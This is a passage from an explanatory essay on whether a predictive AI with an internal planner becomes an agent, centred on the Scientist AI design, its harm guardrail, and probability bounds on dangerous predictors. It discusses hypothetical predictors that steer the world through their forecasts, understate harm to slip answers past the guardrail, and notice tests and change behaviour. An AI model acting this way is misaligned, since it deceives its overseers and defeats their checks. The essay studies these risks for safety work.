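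Written-out reasoning (chain of thought) loosens the limit much further, because the model runs all its layers again for each piece of text it writes. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that a model can't solve problems that inherently need many sequential steps with a fixed number of forward passes, but can if the number grows in proportion to the problem. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) adds that the model must be able to control when it stops, because harder problems need longer searches. If a predictor searches in its text, a penalty on long answers would penalize each step of the search, much as the linear speed penalty does.

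A model that is allowed to write out its reasoning may still not learn to search. In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the difficult tasks were puzzles whose structure doesn't indicate which candidate to try next, so there was no step-by-step reasoning for a model to imitate. The winning entry in a competition on these puzzles had its model memorize a catalogue of candidates that a program had worked out beforehand. The model then only had to recall the relevant candidates and check them. If it checks several and keeps the one that passes, it still fits the definition of an internal optimizer in a small way, but most of the search took place before the model received the question.

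## Whether planning on another's behalf makes the predictor an agent

A predictor may contain a planner, either because a programmer wrote one or because training produced one. The planner works the same way whether the goal it receives is a courier's destination or something else. Whether the predictor is an agent therefore depends on whose goal goes into the planner and what happens to the resulting plan, so finding a planner inside it doesn't settle the question.

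### Forecasting, steering and reasoning like a person

The simplest possibility is that the predictor uses the planner only for forecasting. It gives the planner the courier's destination and reports the resulting plan as its forecast of what the courier will do. The next question may be about a different courier with a different destination, and the predictor does not aim for either courier to arrive.

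A steering predictor would use the same planner to choose its own outputs. Suppose couriers read the forecasts and avoid any street that the predictor says will be crowded. The predictor would search over the forecasts it could publish and score each one by how much it helped to bring about some outcome, such as an empty high street. Unlike a predictor that uses its planner only to forecast, it needs an objective that stays the same from one question to the next, and its search has to determine its outputs, not just its predictions of what someone else will do. It also needs a model of how its outputs affect the world, but any predictor that many people consult needs that just to be accurate.

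The predictor could also have become a humanlike reasoner, because reasoning as people do turned out to be a good way to predict them. It would then need a whole set of human motives, not just one objective, and those motives would have to influence its answers even when the question isn't about a person. Simulating someone in great detail isn't enough. A predictor that simulates Bob for one question and Alice for the next, without carrying over either one's wishes, is still forecasting.

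*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to it). On this account, using a planner to forecast makes a predictor more intelligent but not more goal-directed. A system can also have a preference without searching. The paper's example is a classifier whose training gives double weight to one class. If that class is correct 30% of the time in some situation, the classifier's best answer becomes 46% instead of 30%, although it never compares plans.

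### Two senses of human modelling

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the presence of people in the environment makes mesa-optimizers more likely. A system that models how people plan could probably reuse that machinery to make its own plans. Predicting people might also require a process like human judgment, with its own motives for preferring one decision to another. The effect could extend to tasks that don't mention people, because a model of people is useful for predicting any data that people produced.

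Vladimir Mikulik, one of the paper's co-authors, writes in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies* that this passage "annoyingly conflates two senses of human modelling". In one sense, the system models people as part of the world and might reuse the machinery to make its own plans. In the other, the learned algorithm is itself a humanlike reasoner with humanlike goals, because such a reasoner approximates what people do. Another researcher, Rohin Shah, asked whether the second sense applies only if the system's task is to predict human behaviour. Mikulik agreed that it probably doesn't apply to most tasks, but thought it more likely to apply to distinctly human ones, such as judging criminal cases or writing fiction. He called the argument "pretty speculative".

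The claim about reuse is also only that a system could use its planner for other purposes, not that training would lead it to do so. If a programmer wrote the planner by hand, anyone can read the code and see which goals it receives. Mikulik similarly argues that building optimization into a system gives programmers more control over its objective, provided that the learned parts don't develop optimization of their own. In a trained network, both the planner and whatever calls it are encoded in the weights, so the planner's goals are harder to inspect.

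He also came to think that the word "optimizer" mattered less than he and his co-authors had implied. He wanted to keep the claim that a system's goals can differ from what its training rewarded. By that standard, a predictor that steers by rules of thumb is as much of a problem as one that steers by search.

### How the Scientist AI is meant to stay a predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) describes how the Scientist AI could predict agents, including their plans and deceptions, without selecting its outputs to achieve anything. The system estimates the probability that a given statement is true. It is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a prior over explanations of the world and a fixed set of data. The posterior may be wrong if the data are poor, but it doesn't depend on what happens after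 someone reads the answer.

One part of the design addresses the danger of a humanlike reasoner. Before training, a program rewrites the data to attribute claims to their sources. "The bridge is closed" becomes "a courier said on 3 May that the bridge is closed". The predictor must then estimate separately whether the bridge really is closed, since that would help explain why the courier said so. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat the claims, while the Scientist AI should only learn more about the people who make them. The approach depends on facts explaining what people say better than habits of speech do, which Bengio and colleagues assume and defend informally. They specify what the rewriting program has to do but don't supply a finished one.

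Another part addresses steering by requiring that training never reward, rank or select a predictor for the effects of its answers. This excludes ordinary reinforcement learning, and also subtler feedback such as keeping whichever version made the smallest errors after release, because a predictor could reduce those errors by making the world easier to predict. Researchers who later observe the effects of the answers can record them in the data for a future training run, but can't feed them back into the current one.

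The predictor still learns to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers, because the design uses it as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, a surrounding program uses the predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm would be with and without the release. It withholds the answer if the release would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set amount. For example, a rise from 1% to 2% increases the log-odds by 0.70, so a limit of 0.5 would block the answer. This program acts on predicted consequences, and Bengio and colleagues accept that the complete system may be an agent. Their argument concerns only the predictor, whose target "may contain latent models of malicious agents without being one".

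The Scientist AI would already have a detailed model of its own effects. To turn it into a steering predictor, training would have to add a lasting objective and a way for that objective to change its answers.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even with the guardrail in place, raises the log-odds of a specified harm above a chosen limit, compared with never answering. They measure this harm by the posterior, since nobody knows the true probabilities. To bound the chance that training produces such a predictor, they sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss, so that those in a band are about equally far from the posterior overall. Then

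P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest fraction of any band's predictors that are dangerous before training, when the network's weights are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases that fraction within a band. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band before training, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times as common, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

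Within each band, the share of dangerous predictors after training is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is an average of these shares, weighted by how likely training is to end up in each band, so it can't exceed that limit either.

The argument therefore depends on both factors being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 replies for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. They expect C_bad to be small because training gets no signal about harm. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident if something it rewards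 tends to accompany danger.

The bound also doesn't establish whether the posterior itself would be a good enough guardrail. Many answers that are each acceptable to release could together create a serious risk. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and the effects added up, a risk of one in a million would become about 2%. Bengio and colleagues list the posterior's adequacy as a guardrail as a separate assumption. They also assume that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the posterior, and they exclude human misuse and honest mistakes.

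Misuse is a particular concern for a predictor that plans well on other people's behalf, because a forecast of what an expert would do can serve as a plan. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version might have to block questions about agents' behaviour, such as how an expert chemist would make LSD.

### Why training would not remove the planner

The training loss depends only on the probabilities the predictor gives. Bengio and colleagues define it so that it is zero exactly when every probability matches the posterior. A network that finds the courier's next move with breadth-first search therefore has the same loss as one that looks it up in a table, provided both report the same probabilities. A planner used only for honest forecasts adds no prediction error, so the loss does not penalize it. The planner may well reduce the error when a courier faces an unfamiliar closure.

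What the loss does penalize is a false answer. Suppose the posterior gives a 30% chance of harm and a steering predictor reports 1% to get an answer past the guardrail. Measured in bits, as in the courier calculations, the average penalty is

0.3 × log₂(0.30/0.01) + 0.7 × log₂(0.70/0.99) ≈ 1.12 bits

An extra loss of about one bit is large for a single question, but if one in 10,000 training questions is of this kind, the average loss rises by 0.0001 bits. A predictor that answered only these questions dishonestly would look almost as accurate as an honest one. Bengio and colleagues therefore require safety questions to have a minimum weight in training.

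The penalty is therefore small if the lies are rare enough, so the argument has to rely more on dangerous predictors being uncommon. A planner matters here because it can produce coordinated errors from a single cause. The 10,000 misjudgments in the chatbot example are almost impossibly unlikely to occur together if they are separate accidents, but a network that already plans might need only an objective and a connection to its outputs to make all of them. If these additions take 100 bits to describe, a prior that halves a program's probability for each extra bit makes the predictor about 10^30 times less probable. That factor is still very large, but it is far smaller than 10^20,000.

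Real networks don't follow such a prior exactly. Bengio and colleagues support their estimate with a geometric argument. Among predictors with the same total error, there are far more ways to spread the errors over all possible questions than to concentrate them on the few that enable a particular harm. They acknowledge that this argument weakens if predictors can vary in the directions that produce harmful errors without much change in the loss. A shared planner is one plausible reason many answers might vary together.

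The planner could also make C_bad larger. Training may build the planner because it improves forecasts, and the planner would then be available for steering, even though training never rewarded steering. The design does not reward taking the remaining steps.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an inner optimizer in the weights remains a concern, since it could explain most subjects coherently while steering the answers that matter for safety. They reply that it would have to be detectable either in its explanations or in a pattern of coordinated errors. The explanations come from a separate component that proposes relevant statements in ordinary language, and the predictor then evaluates them. But the predictor can also answer without this component, and Bengio and colleagues accept that some of its internal beliefs might never be put into words. In those cases, only the argument about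 coordinated errors applies. Their safety case therefore depends on reuse of the planner for steering being rare and carrying a penalty, and merely renaming the planner a model of other people would not change the strength of that case.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A predictor can sometimes steer without making any errors. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a number moves one step right or left at a time. The chance that it moves right equals the published forecast if the forecast is between 25% and 75%, so any forecast in this range is accurate. A predictor could bring the number to 3 by forecasting a 75% chance of a move right whenever it is below 3, and a 25% chance whenever it is above. Comparing these forecasts with the results would show no errors.

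Bengio and colleagues exclude this behaviour with a symmetry condition. If exchanging two sets of possible futures leaves the prior and the past unchanged, it should leave the predictor's answers unchanged too. In the example, right and left are interchangeable, so a 75% chance of moving right from position 1 requires a 25% chance of moving right from −1. The predictor that steers towards 3 violates the condition because it gives 75% at both positions, but a predictor that steers towards 0 satisfies it because its behaviour is the same in the mirror image.

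The posterior always satisfies this condition, but a partly trained predictor may not. Bengio and colleagues therefore impose it on the training process, which must treat a predictor and its mirror image alike. They say this is hard to verify from the predictor's behaviour.

The design also takes the choice of forecast away from the predictor. The surrounding program queries the predictor for the chance of a move right if the published forecast were 40%, then if it were 60%, and so on. Each query has one correct answer. The program then chooses among the forecasts that would come true if published, using rules that people have written and checked. It might pick the one with the least risk of harm or, as Fornasiere and colleagues suggest, the one that commits least about the future. This moves the decision into code that people can read, but it relies on the predictor answering the queries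 accurately, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem.

### What would distinguish forecasting from steering

If acting well required different outputs from predicting well, a loss of accuracy might reveal that a predictor had begun to act. Bengio and colleagues cite *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024), by Margaret Li and colleagues, whose subtitle describes a trade-off between modelling the world and modelling an agent. The courier's grid shows one way this trade-off can arise. When the courier has two equally good moves and β is 1, an accurate forecast gives each of them 44% and the two wrong moves 6% each, with an average error of 1.53 bits. A system that has to reach the destination does better to commit to one good move. If it gave that move 97% and the others 1% each, it would almost never go the wrong way, but those probabilities would have an average error of 3.74 bits as a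 forecast of the courier.

This conflict arises because the same probabilities serve as both forecast and choice. A system could avoid it by forecasting honestly and then choosing the most probable move in a separate step. It could also steer on very few questions, which would hardly affect its average accuracy. Accuracy is therefore weak evidence either way about whether a system is steering.

A better sign would be errors that change to keep producing the same outcome. Suppose couriers avoid streets that are forecast to be crowded, and the predictor consistently overstates crowding on the high street. This might be an ordinary bias, or the predictor might be keeping the street empty. Researchers could reverse the forecast's effect, for instance by paying couriers a bonus to serve streets forecast to be crowded. A predictor with an ordinary bias should go on overstating the crowding. If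 the predictor starts to understate the crowding, so that couriers still stay away, it is probably steering them. The test could fail if the predictor recognized the experiment, and Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems detected tests and changed their behaviour.

To test whether dangerous predictors in general are rare, Bengio and colleagues propose training many networks from different random starting points and searching for harmful ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would show that they are not rare, but finding none would not prove that they are.

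Researchers could also look inside the network, as they did with the networks that play Sokoban. In a forecasting predictor, replacing the internal representation of one courier's destination should change the forecast for that courier but not unrelated answers. Deleting the representation should make the forecast worse. A steering predictor should also contain an objective that affects its answers about many people and places. Deleting that objective should make some of those answers more accurate, especially where a false answer would have helped achieve it.
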